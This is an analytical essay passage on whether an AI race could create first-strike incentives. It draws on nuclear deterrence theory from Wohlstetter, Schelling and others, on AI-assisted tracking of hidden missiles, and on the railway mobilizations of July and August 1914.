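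Kreps assumes that governments could observe some of each other's progress, for example through published test results and developers' use of computing power. She also sees AGI as a tool for avoiding war, because governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Several countries could build their own systems and agree on common methods for testing them. She admits that a state that revealed its progress while its rival did not could put itself at a disadvantage.

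The history of 1914 gives some reason to doubt this. Europe's general staffs knew a good deal about the size of one another's armies but misjudged how those armies would fare in battle, and better information about numbers would not have corrected that. A government today could likewise know how many chips its rival has and still be wrong about whether a six-month lead would be decisive. Foch explained away the results of recent wars, and an AI forecast would help only if leaders believed it when it contradicted their generals.

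Speed may also undermine the openness that Kreps's argument requires. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that competition already leads companies to shorten safety testing. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and deliberately speeding up would gain little.

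### Who gains from the story of a race

Snyder explained the cult partly by looking at which organizations benefited from it. Some critics now ask who benefits from the supposed AI race between the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Its author also wrote a paper on the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

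Transformer traces the story back to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used the story to argue against regulation and for more Pentagon spending on AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (then Facebook) told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI services to the US military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

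The same story can justify opposite policies. Anthropic has used the threat from China to argue for stricter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The policies that companies attach to the race therefore seem to depend a good deal on their interests. But people who profit from a warning may still be right, and Transformer accepts that some of them sincerely believe it. Transformer's main funder, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research groups that shaped American policy on China and AI.

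Transformer also argues that the story misrepresents China. The Chinese government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. This is good evidence that China isn't running a crash program now, but a shortage of advanced chips could explain some of its caution, and its priorities might change if that shortage ended.

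In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that being first in AI would not bring a lasting advantage. They point out that the space race ended with the Moon landing, whereas competition in AI has no endpoint. Knowledge about AI also spreads quickly, so the leader's progress helps its rivals. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept the methods secret. But competitors now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

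The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a similar case against deregulating AI for the sake of a lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such figures cover released models, so they reveal little about systems that governments or companies keep private.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last. A few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because its ideas spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. An AI that could improve itself might still create a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. They may be right, but this is a forecast, and the case for racing depends mainly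 on the possibility that it is wrong.

There is also evidence that the competition is real. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has said of military AI that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its models. Anthropic has an interest in tighter controls, but if the accusation is accurate, those companies are trying hard to catch up.

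Arbel and Tokson say that only conquest, or a credible threat of annihilation, could turn a temporary lead into permanent victory. They mean this as a reason not to race, but a government that is behind could take it as a reason to fear the leader, especially if the leader keeps talking about dominance. Like Rendall and colleagues, they fear that talk of a race can bring one about. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, heard a small example at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where a Chinese participant said that the opening of the Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

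Assuming that a decisive lead is impossible would also be a mistake. If self-improving AI did produce one, a government that had dismissed the idea would be as unprepared as France was in 1940. To get some evidence before they act, governments could measure how long rivals take to match a model that its developer has withheld from the public, and whether that delay is growing or shrinking.

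## First-strike incentives and crisis stability

In 1914 governments worried about losing a head start of two to four days. With nuclear weapons, half an hour might decide a war if the attacker could use it to destroy the forces its victim needed to retaliate. American strategists worked out most of the implications between 1958 and 1961, and people who study AI and nuclear war still use their concepts.

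### Wohlstetter's gun duel

In the 1950s most Western politicians and commentators thought nuclear war had become almost impossible. Both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, so starting a war looked like suicide. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle.

Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, thought this was wishful. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), published in shorter form in *Foreign Affairs* the next year, he argued that a country deters an attack only if it can strike back after suffering one. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Russians had 10,000 warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that the bombers would first have to survive the attack. He put a bomber's chance of surviving at about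 one in a million, even if the Americans spread them over ten bases in extremely strong shelters.

A retaliatory force had to meet six requirements. It had to be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there and destroy its targets despite any shelters. Each weapon had its own weak point. Submarines, for example, were easy to hide but might be hard to reach with orders during a war.

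Wohlstetter wrote that if each superpower could destroy the other's forces by attacking first, they would be like gunmen in an old Western, for whom any delay is extremely risky. If both could retaliate after being hit, they could take their time over a doubtful warning. By this reasoning, some new American weapons looked like liabilities. The United States was planning to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, apparently without shelters. The missiles would be useful for a surprise attack but probably would not survive one, so Wohlstetter thought they might provoke the Soviet Union instead of deterring it. The Jupiters in Turkey became an issue in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

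Some of his assumptions now look too gloomy. He expected a vast increase in the attack that the Soviet Union could launch with little warning, but in 1961 it had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. He also thought Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses, since their country had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that real leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder. If Bundy was right, a small chance of retaliation deters about as well as a large one. But this applies to a leader who can choose peace, while one who is convinced that the bombs are coming anyway has to choose between striking first and being struck first.

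### How likely an attack has to be

Suppose that a country loses 40 units in a war if it strikes first and 100 if its enemy does, and loses nothing if there is peace. If *p* is the probability that the enemy will attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, while the loss from striking first is 40. Striking first therefore gives the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than 0.4, so a leader should wait if they think the chance of attack is 30% but strike if they think it is 50%.

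Now suppose both countries put most of their missiles where the other can't find them. A first strike then destroys few of them, and the country that launches it suffers almost as much as its victim. If striking first brings a loss of 90, it is the better choice only when *p* is greater than 0.9, so a leader would have to be nearly certain that an attack was coming.

The threshold is the ratio of the two losses, so it stays the same if a more destructive war raises both in proportion. With losses of 400 and 1,000, it would still be 0.4. More destructive weapons may make leaders less willing to start a war, but they don't give them more reason to wait once they expect one.

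The example helps to separate three ideas that discussions of nuclear weapons often run together.

- **Deterrence** can keep both countries from attacking in peacetime even when the threshold is 0.4, because neither wants a war that costs it 40.
- **Crisis stability** is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains enough by striking first to be tempted to do so. A threshold of 0.4 is dangerous because a bad crisis could push a leader's fear past it.
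- **Arms-race stability** is the condition in which neither side has a strong reason to build more weapons.

An arms race can make a crisis safer. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this with a calculation in which each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile, and a country needs about 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively.

| Missiles the victim has | Missiles the attacker must fire to leave fewer than 100 | Attacker's missiles per missile attacked |
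|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | More than 800 | 2 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 | 3 |

If each side has 200 missiles, one of them needs to add only a few for a successful first strike. If each has 800, one side would have to triple its force, which would be expensive and hard to hide.

A treaty can prevent an arms race and still leave each side with an incentive to strike first. From the 1970s, the superpowers put several warheads on each missile. If a treaty had fixed both sides at 100 missiles with ten warheads each, neither would have been free to race, but either could have used 20 of its missiles to aim two warheads at every missile on the other side. The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect.

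### Fear of the other side's fear

So far the probability of attack has been one leader's estimate, but the enemy is making an estimate too, and each depends on the other. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), introduces the problem with a burglar. A householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on.

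Schelling asked whether two sides' fear of each other's fear can make a small danger large even if both reason well. His first answer was no. He gave peace a value of 1, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5 and being surprised −0.5. He also supposed that each side might attack irrationally or by mistake, with a probability that both sides know. If that probability is below 50% on each side, both wait, and the only danger is an irrational or mistaken attack. If it is above 50%, both are certain to attack, because that probability alone makes attacking the better choice. Fear of the other's fear adds nothing in either case.

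The example with costs of 40 and 100 also has a sharp threshold, but it slightly exaggerates the temptation to strike because it assumes that a first strike always lands first. If simultaneous attacks would cost each side 70, the threshold under Schelling's rule rises from 0.4 to about 0.57. With protected forces and a cost of 95 for simultaneous attacks, it rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

Schelling noticed that the result changes when people have different thresholds, as the members of a committee voting on an attack might. The same happens when leaders don't know what sort of leader they are facing. Suppose that 10% of possible leaders would strike whatever they expected the other side to do, and that the rest fall into groups of 10%, each with a higher threshold than the last.

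| Leaders | Strike if they think the chance of attack exceeds | Chance of attack once they would strike |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% | Always strike | 10% |
| Second 10% | 9% | 20% |
| Third 10% | 19% | 30% |
| Fourth 10% | 29% | 40% |
| … | … | … |
| Last 10% | 89% | 100% |

If everyone knows that at least 10% of leaders would strike, that risk is enough to make a second group strike too. The chance of attack is then 20%, which is enough to make a third group strike. The fear spreads in this way until even the most peaceful leaders strike, although nine in ten would have preferred peace.

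If the third group's threshold is 25% instead of 19%, the process stops at 20%, and the other 80% of leaders wait. But a false report could restart it by convincing everyone that the chance of attack was 26%. The third group would then strike, raising the actual chance to 30%. That is above the fourth group's threshold, so the process would continue until every leader struck.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a general version of this for two states deciding whether to build new weapons. Possible governments can be ordered from the most willing to arm to the least, and each has a threshold, the chance of a rival arming that would make it arm too. Roughly speaking, fear spreads to all of them if, for every government, the share of governments more willing to arm is at least as large as its threshold. Baliga and Sjöström call this the *multiplier condition*.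 In the example, 20% of leaders are more willing to arm than the third group, which is enough when that group's threshold is 19% but too little when it is 25%. When the condition holds, even a tiny share of governments that would always arm makes an arms race certain. When it fails, restraint becomes possible if a government gains little by arming while its rival does not, although both states may still arm.

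A later and simpler version, *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), includes some leaders who would not attack even if they were sure the other side would. In this model, a leader's penalty for attacking can be anything from 0 to some maximum, with every value equally likely. If the maximum is 100 and a leader gains 5 by catching a peaceful rival off guard, 5% of leaders always attack. How many others attack depends on how much a leader loses by being caught off guard.

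| Loss from being caught off guard | Leaders who would never attack | Leaders who attack |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45% | 10% |
| 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 95 | 5% | 50% |
| 100 or more | None | 100% |

The share of leaders who actually want to attack is 5% in every row. The danger increases because being attacked first gets worse, and it increases fastest in the last rows.

Baliga and Sjöström also show that talk can help, even though anyone can lie. In their 2004 model, moderately tough governments admit that they are tough, because they mainly want to know what the rival will do. The toughest governments pretend to be peaceful. Two governments that both talk tough can then trust each other, since neither is the toughest kind. If the toughest governments are rare, an arms race that would have been certain becomes unlikely. But this works only if the gain from moving first is small. If the gain is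 so large that a leader would strike even when sure that the rival would wait, talk can't help.

### False alarms and padlocks

Talk also doesn't help much against errors in warning systems, which Schelling thought were a more realistic way for fear to compound. An army has to decide how much evidence it needs before it treats a warning as real. If it requires too much, it risks missing an actual attack, and if it requires too little, it risks launching over a false alarm, such as a flock of birds. A government that becomes more afraid will usually require less evidence, which makes an accidental attack more likely, so its rival requires less as well. Both would be safer if they agreed to require more, but neither can see how much evidence the other has told its officers to wait for.

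In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Relations between the superpowers were very bad that autumn, and another officer might have needed less evidence to believe the report.

Schelling concluded that a country can benefit from making its enemy safer. He compared the two sides to partners who don't trust each other and keep two locks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Similarly, a rich country might pay for its rival's warning system or give up some of its own ability to attack by surprise.

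Schelling was also suspicious of disarmament that began with the most horrible weapons. An inaccurate missile that can only destroy cities is useless for disarming an enemy, so its owner has no reason to fire it first. An accurate missile aimed at other missiles loses much of its value if its owner waits to fire it. Schelling therefore welcomed submarines that nobody could find, and preferred that both sides have them. He thought the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines in order to hide its own better, while hoping that no good way existed. He admitted that this kind of peace amounted to each side holding the other's population hostage.

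Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin developed these ideas into a program in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely or less violent, or reduces the cost of preparing for it. An agreement to build more submarines could qualify. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, reprinted in *Daedalus* in 2005, Schelling wrote that countries could cooperate in this way without giving up a national military policy.

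Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) found in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* that larger stocks of weapons help keep the peace if each side knows exactly how the other sees the situation. If the two sides are unsure of this, more weapons can make cooperation harder, because being attacked first becomes more frightening.

### How often preemptive wars happen

Preemptive wars have been rarer than one would expect if reciprocal fear were so dangerous. Dan Reiter's "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995) found only three among the more than 60 wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker feared being attacked in the near future, which excluded preventive wars.

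Even these three cases are debatable. Van Evera himself calls the First World War only modestly preemptive. China joined a war that was already under way. Some historians doubt that Israeli leaders expected Egypt to attack within days, although Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. A looser rule would add cases, but Reiter's rule makes sense for this question because most attackers fear something and nearly all claim to be defending themselves.

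One explanation for the low number is that attacking first hurts a state politically. On the morning of 6 October 1973, the Israeli government knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a preemptive air strike, largely because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it seemed to have started the war.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short teaching page, summarizes a more general reason to expect few preemptive wars. War is destructive, so two states can usually find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and war would do damage worth 10 to each of them. Each expects 40 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better than war. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 55%, each expects 45 from attacking, and fewer divisions will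 satisfy both. At 65%, each expects 55. No division of 100 can give both of them 55, so one of them will attack. A first-strike advantage therefore has to be large compared with the damage from war to cause a war by itself. A smaller advantage leaves less room for compromise, which can contribute to wars that Reiter would attribute to other causes.

Schelling's defenders can reply that preemptive wars may be rare because governments take care to avoid them. They build submarines, keep their armies back from tense borders and set up hotlines. A count of wars also leaves out crises that came close and ended peacefully, so a low count doesn't show that the danger is small. This reply is reasonable, but it could excuse almost any lack of evidence, so its defenders should be able to name cases in which fear of surprise attack led governments to change their forces. One good example is the American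 decision in the 1950s to bring many bombers home from vulnerable overseas bases.

Reiter's count makes it hard to believe that armies on alert regularly cause wars between governments that want peace. It is less reassuring about the worst outcomes, because his three cases include one of the deadliest wars in history, and all of them were between states that could survive losing the first battle. Schelling later applied his own reasoning to the mobilizations of 1914, when moving first could gain a few days, a much less valuable advantage than a successful nuclear first strike would bring.

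### Finding the hidden missiles

Nuclear deterrence today relies heavily on hiding weapons. Missile submarines survive because they are quiet and the ocean is large, and mobile missiles survive because trucks can move them before an attacker's warheads arrive. In their nuclear example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe supposed that AI could weaken this second-strike capability by making both easier to find.

Submarines make faint sounds and disturb the water around them. Mobile launchers appear now and then in satellite images, and their crews use radios and need fuel. Each clue is weak, and there are too many for people to examine, but AI could combine them, learn the habits of particular crews and predict where a launcher would go next.

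An attacker also needs recent information. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometers an hour, and a warhead destroys it if it lands within 3 kilometers. If the attacker's information is 30 minutes old when the warhead arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of its last known position, and covering that area would take at least 45 warheads. If sensors could update the warhead in flight, so that the information was five minutes old, the launcher could be at most 3.3 kilometers away, and three warheads would cover the area.

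Countries with small nuclear forces have the most to fear from a first strike. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy would need to find only that one and destroy the others in port. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and relies partly on mobile launchers. In the *Hobbesian Trap* model, better tracking would increase the loss from being caught off guard. When that loss rises from 80 to 95, the share of leaders who attack rises from 20% to 50%, even though the share who want war stays the same.

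LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that whether AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the race to AGI. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner won't rule the world, and if AGI undermines it, everyone is in greater danger whoever wins. The second half of this argument may not persuade a government that expects to win, since it may think it could safely disarm its rival. Whether any government could do so is therefore important.

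Some scholars think nuclear forces were already becoming more vulnerable before the latest AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors were making these forces much easier to destroy than during the Cold War. They said hardening and hiding had both become less effective, and that countries with small arsenals would be affected first.

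Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, doubts that AI will make war transparent. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) he argues that finding an enemy's whole force is an extremely complex problem, and that AI can help the side that is hiding as well as the side searching. It could, for example, plan movements that look random or design convincing decoys. In the Gulf War of 1991 Iraq, without AI, used decoys and kept its Scud missile launchers moving. American and allied aircraft flew many hundreds of sorties against the launchers, but a US Air Force study afterwards found no proof that they had destroyed any mobile ones. Sensors have improved enormously since then, so the case is weaker evidence of how hard the problem is now.

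Decoys are effective because even a few mistakes could be disastrous for the attacker. Suppose a country has 100 real launchers and 400 decoys, and an AI system correctly identifies 95% of the real ones. If the attacker destroyed only those, five launchers would survive, and each could destroy a city. The attacker could instead fire at everything that might be real, but it would use many more warheads on decoys.

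James Fearon makes a similar case in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks that even AGI would be unlikely to give a government enough confidence to attempt a disarming strike, because the operation would be very complex, the other side could use decoys, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. If an attacker had to destroy 200 targets and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. A navy can practice following one submarine, but it can't practice sinking every submarine while destroying every launcher on land. An AI simulation could contain an error that no exercise had revealed, and that error might make the whole plan fail at once.

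These arguments are strong when a government is calmly considering an attack, but weaker when one side merely fears that its forces have become easy to find. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a podcast interview from November 2025, the two Carnegie Endowment fellows said that AI will not let any country dominate the world while its rivals can still retaliate, but warned that it could encourage arms races and riskier postures and leave leaders very little time to respond. A country that doubts its missiles will survive may send more of them out of their bases, authorize officers to fire if they lose contact with the capital, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. All of these steps make a false alarm more dangerous, and a rival could mistake some of them for preparations to strike.

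Fearon accepts that reciprocal fear could become a real danger in an intense crisis. In the first example, if better tracking reduced the loss from striking first from 90 to 80, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. This would make no difference in an ordinary year, when nobody thinks the chance of attack is anywhere near 80%. It would matter if two governments believed war was almost certain, because each would then be weighing an unreliable first strike against being hit first.

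In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement reduces the risk that a machine will start a war by mistake, but it leaves both countries free to use AI to look for each other's missiles, which could make the people in control more afraid to wait.

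## Railway timetables and the decisions of 29 July to 1 August 1914

The head start that governments feared losing in 1914 depended on trains. Continental armies kept only some of their soldiers in uniform in peacetime. Most of the rest were reservists who had served as conscripts and gone home. A government that expected war had to recall them, equip them and carry them to the frontier before the enemy did the same.

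A German reservist reported to a depot and collected a uniform, boots and a rifle. Once his regiment was at full strength, it took military trains to an assembly area near the border. Guns, ammunition, horses, fodder and wagons travelled too, and units combined into larger ones until whole armies were complete, as The National Archives' *Timetable mobilisation* describes. Britain was the exception because it had no conscription and only a small army to send.

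According to Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), a single German army corps needed 6,010 railway wagons, which made up 140 trains, and as many trains again for its supplies. The historian Holger Herwig puts the whole German deployment at about 11,000 trains, which carried 2.1 million men and 600,000 horses in 13 days. About 2,150 trains crossed one Rhine bridge at Cologne between 2 and 18 August, or about one every 11 minutes. Russia's task was harder because, by Tuchman's figures, its average reservist had to travel 700 miles, four times as far as the average German.

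Planners fixed all this in advance because a railway line can carry only a limited number of trains. If trains leave every 20 minutes for a 15-hour journey, one corps fills the line for almost two days, and 45 trains are on the way at any moment. If the government orders a halt, each of the 45 needs a siding, and the men and horses inside need food and water. If it orders them to go somewhere else, each needs a new path through junctions that other trains are already using. The Germans ran their military trains at the same slow speed, about 20 miles an hour, so that none would catch up with the one ahead.

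### What happened at the end of the line

The French and Russian armies could have mobilized and then waited behind their frontiers, at least for some weeks. On 30 July the French government ordered its troops to stay about ten kilometers back from the German border, and when it mobilized two days later it told the public that mobilization was not war. Tsar Nicholas telegraphed the Kaiser on 31 July that, for technical reasons, he could not stop Russia's preparations, but that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria-Hungary went on.

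Germany's army could not mobilize and then wait, because its plan began with the seizure of Liège. Six brigades, still at peacetime strength, had to storm the Belgian fortress before its garrison was ready, and they crossed the border on 4 August, the third day of mobilization. Other troops had to occupy Luxembourg on the first day to secure its railways. But the main German armies did not advance until about 18 August. Until then, most German soldiers, like French and Russian soldiers, were travelling, unloading and waiting. Moltke's staff had planned an attack for the third day because the right wing had to pass through the narrow gap at Liège, not because the railway timetable made it necessary.

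The plan also gave Germany a reason to hurry that the others lacked. Germany could mobilize faster than Russia, so it would leave its eastern border thinly defended and try to beat France before the Russians were ready. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains that if Germany waited while Russia prepared, it would have to divide its army between east and west and could no longer hope for a quick victory over France.

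### Russia mobilizes twice

Russia's ministers approved the first military preparations on 24 and 25 July and tried to keep them secret. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July and was shelling Belgrade by the next morning. Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, wanted to show that Russia would not give way, without provoking Germany. He therefore favoured a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone, in the military districts of Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan.

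The Russian General Staff had no worked-out plan for a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone. The Warsaw district bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary, so leaving it out would hamper a war against either. Officers also warned that a partial mobilization would throw a later general one into confusion, and they advised mobilizing fully or not at all.

The Tsar changed his mind twice in two days. On the evening of 29 July General Sergei Dobrorolsky, the head of the army's mobilization section, was at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg, ready to send the order for general mobilization. The Tsar, who had just received a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser, cancelled it, and the order for partial mobilization went out around midnight instead. The next afternoon Sazonov persuaded the Tsar that war was coming anyway. The chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, had said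 that once he got the order again he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel it. The order for general mobilization went out at about six o'clock.

According to HistoryNet, guards hurried to the railway bridges, locomotives came back from the Polish frontier, and railway companies threw civilian freight out of boxcars to make room for soldiers.

This episode is hard to reconcile with the view that railway timetables determined the decisions. The Tsar stopped a general mobilization by telephone, though only just before the telegrams went out. The change from partial to general mobilization, which the staff had thought so dangerous, took less than a day and came when the partial mobilization had hardly begun. On the other hand, Yanushkevich's remark about the telephone shows that he very much wanted the decision to be irreversible.

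### Germany's reply

On Trachtenberg's reading, the news of Russia's partial mobilization shook Bethmann Hollweg. Until then he had backed Austria-Hungary in the hope that Russia was bluffing. At three in the morning on 30 July he told Vienna to accept a negotiated solution, because Germany would not let itself be dragged "wantonly and without regard to our advice, into a world conflagration". He had about 33 hours to make this work before Berlin learned, shortly before noon on 31 July, that Russia had ordered general mobilization.

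Germany proclaimed a state of "imminent danger of war" and gave Russia 12 hours to stop its military measures. It gave France 18 hours to say whether it would stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. If France agreed, the German ambassador was to demand the fortresses of Toul and Verdun as a guarantee. He never made the demand, because France replied that it would act in accordance with its interests. On the afternoon of 1 August, France and Germany ordered general mobilization within the same hour, and that evening Germany declared war on Russia.

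### The Kaiser's request

Just after the Kaiser signed the order, a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, his ambassador in London. It suggested that Britain would stay neutral and guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and said that Germany would now have to fight only Russia, so the whole army could march east.

Moltke refused, saying that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men and that the Kaiser would get a disorganized mob with no supplies. The arrangements had taken a year of work, he said, and nobody could alter them now. The Kaiser replied, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," referring to the elder Moltke, who had directed the Prussian army in its victories of 1866 and 1870. HistoryNet, which tells the story, adds that the staff's yearly railway exercises had included rerouting trains. But the plan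 for an attack in the east, which Moltke had dropped in 1913, was more than a year out of date.

As a compromise, the two men agreed that the trains would keep running west and the army would turn east later if Britain kept its promise. The Kaiser also forbade the move into Luxembourg, over Moltke's protests. A company of infantry had already seized a railway station there when the order arrived, and a second party had to drive over and explain that it was a mistake. Late that evening, a telegram from King George V showed that Lichnowsky had misunderstood the offer. The Kaiser told Moltke that he could now do as he liked.

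The railways did not determine the outcome. The Kaiser stopped one part of the German plan, and the offer he wanted to accept turned out not to exist.

Officers argued afterwards about whether Moltke had told the truth. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the General Staff's railway section, took Moltke's answer as a slur on his old department. In a 1925 book he set out how the railways could have put four of the seven German armies in the east by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west. Under Wilhelm Groener, who ran the section in August 1914, the railways moved two corps and a cavalry division from the western front to East Prussia at the end of that month, and far larger forces in the autumn. This suggests that Moltke, who had answered on the spot, was too gloomy about the railways.

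But those moves came after the first deployment had finished, when the lines were clearer. Staabs also had years to work on his timetable, while Groener would have had hours. Moltke's stronger objection was military, since France was mobilizing too and nobody in Berlin could be sure that a British promise would hold it back once the German army had gone.

### How the trains became a lesson

Tuchman presented the scene as a tragedy caused by machinery. *The Railways of August 1914* (Trainwatchers Journal, 2014) reprints her passage in which Moltke is appalled at the thought of throwing his "marvelous machinery of mobilization" into reverse. She wrote more generally that the heads of government tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Her book had a very large readership, including President Kennedy.

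Thomas Schelling proposed a mechanism for the idea in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) excerpts at length. He thought the railways and the reserve system together formed a machine that was both hard and dangerous to stop. Because a country prepared for war with the same steps it would take to launch one, an enemy could not tell which it was doing. His example was Russia's choice on 29 July between full mobilization, which would threaten Germany, and partial mobilization, which would leave Russia exposed to Germany.

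Schelling found the same pattern in the weapons of his own time. Bombers that took off on a warning were safe from attack on the ground, but they burned fuel. If their commanders called them back, they landed with tired crews and empty tanks, and for a while they were more vulnerable than before. Crews could not keep missiles with refrigerated liquid fuel ready indefinitely either. In both cases, getting ready created a moment at which a leader had to attack or become less ready, and Schelling said such procedures could "coerce decisions".

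His lesson was fairly hopeful, because engineers can design weapons differently. Solid-fuel missiles don't need fueling before launch, and submarines can wait. If neither side has to fire first to save its forces, he wrote, both can safely follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." He also imagined the great powers of 1914 as islands, with a hundred miles of rough water between each and its worst enemy. The same technology would then have helped the defender. In his account, the danger came from the combination of railways, reserves and geography.

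A. J. P. Taylor, a popular British historian and a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, made the boldest version of the claim when he wrote in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". According to the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing, he held that any change to a mobilization plan meant a delay of at least six months while staffs produced new timetables. Taylor also remarked that in 1914 "the deterrent failed to deter", and that this held a contemporary moral for those who liked to find one. His point was that the general staffs of 1914 had believed their mobilization plans could keep the peace, as Schelling later believed well-designed weapons could.

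Taylor's figure of six months is hard to defend as a general rule, since Staabs's figure was two weeks and Russia replaced one mobilization with another overnight. The strongest evidence for Taylor comes from Austria-Hungary. On 31 July its chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, wanted to send the Second Army, which was already leaving for the Serbian front, to face the Russians in Galicia instead. His railway officers told him that this would cause chaos, so the troops went on to the Danube. Many of them came back later in August, too late for the first battles against Russia. Historians have disagreed about whether the railway officers were right or Conrad was glad of the excuse.

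### What the leaders knew

In "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990/91), Trachtenberg rejected the idea of a runaway crisis. He argued that politicians understood very well what mobilization would lead to, whereas the argument that schedules forced the war usually assumes they did not. Germany's plan was no great secret, and French and Russian officers had treated general mobilization as equivalent to war since they first negotiated their alliance in the 1890s. On 29 July Bethmann Hollweg warned Sazonov that if Russia's measures continued, Germany would have to mobilize and a European war would almost certainly follow. Sazonov concluded that war was unavoidable, and on Trachtenberg's reading this was why he then hurried to get general mobilization.

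Trachtenberg also argues that the German generals did not push the civilians aside. Moltke and the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, were demanding military measures from 29 July, and Bethmann Hollweg put them off. On the evening of 30 July he promised them a decision by noon the next day, but news of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin before the deadline and made the decision easy.

There is evidence on the other side. Moltke telegraphed Vienna on 30 July to urge Austria-Hungary to mobilize against Russia, while his own chancellor was urging it to negotiate. Leopold von Berchtold reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin. The German ambassador in St Petersburg recalled Sazonov asking him, in the last days of July, whether mobilization really meant war for Germany too. He replied that in theory it might not, but that once someone pressed the button the machinery would not stop.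 The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, who wrote one of the fullest accounts of the crisis, attributed much of the trouble to civilians' ignorance of what mobilization involved. Michael Howard, whom Schelling quotes, similarly complained of the "bland ignorance among national leaders" of the system their security depended on.

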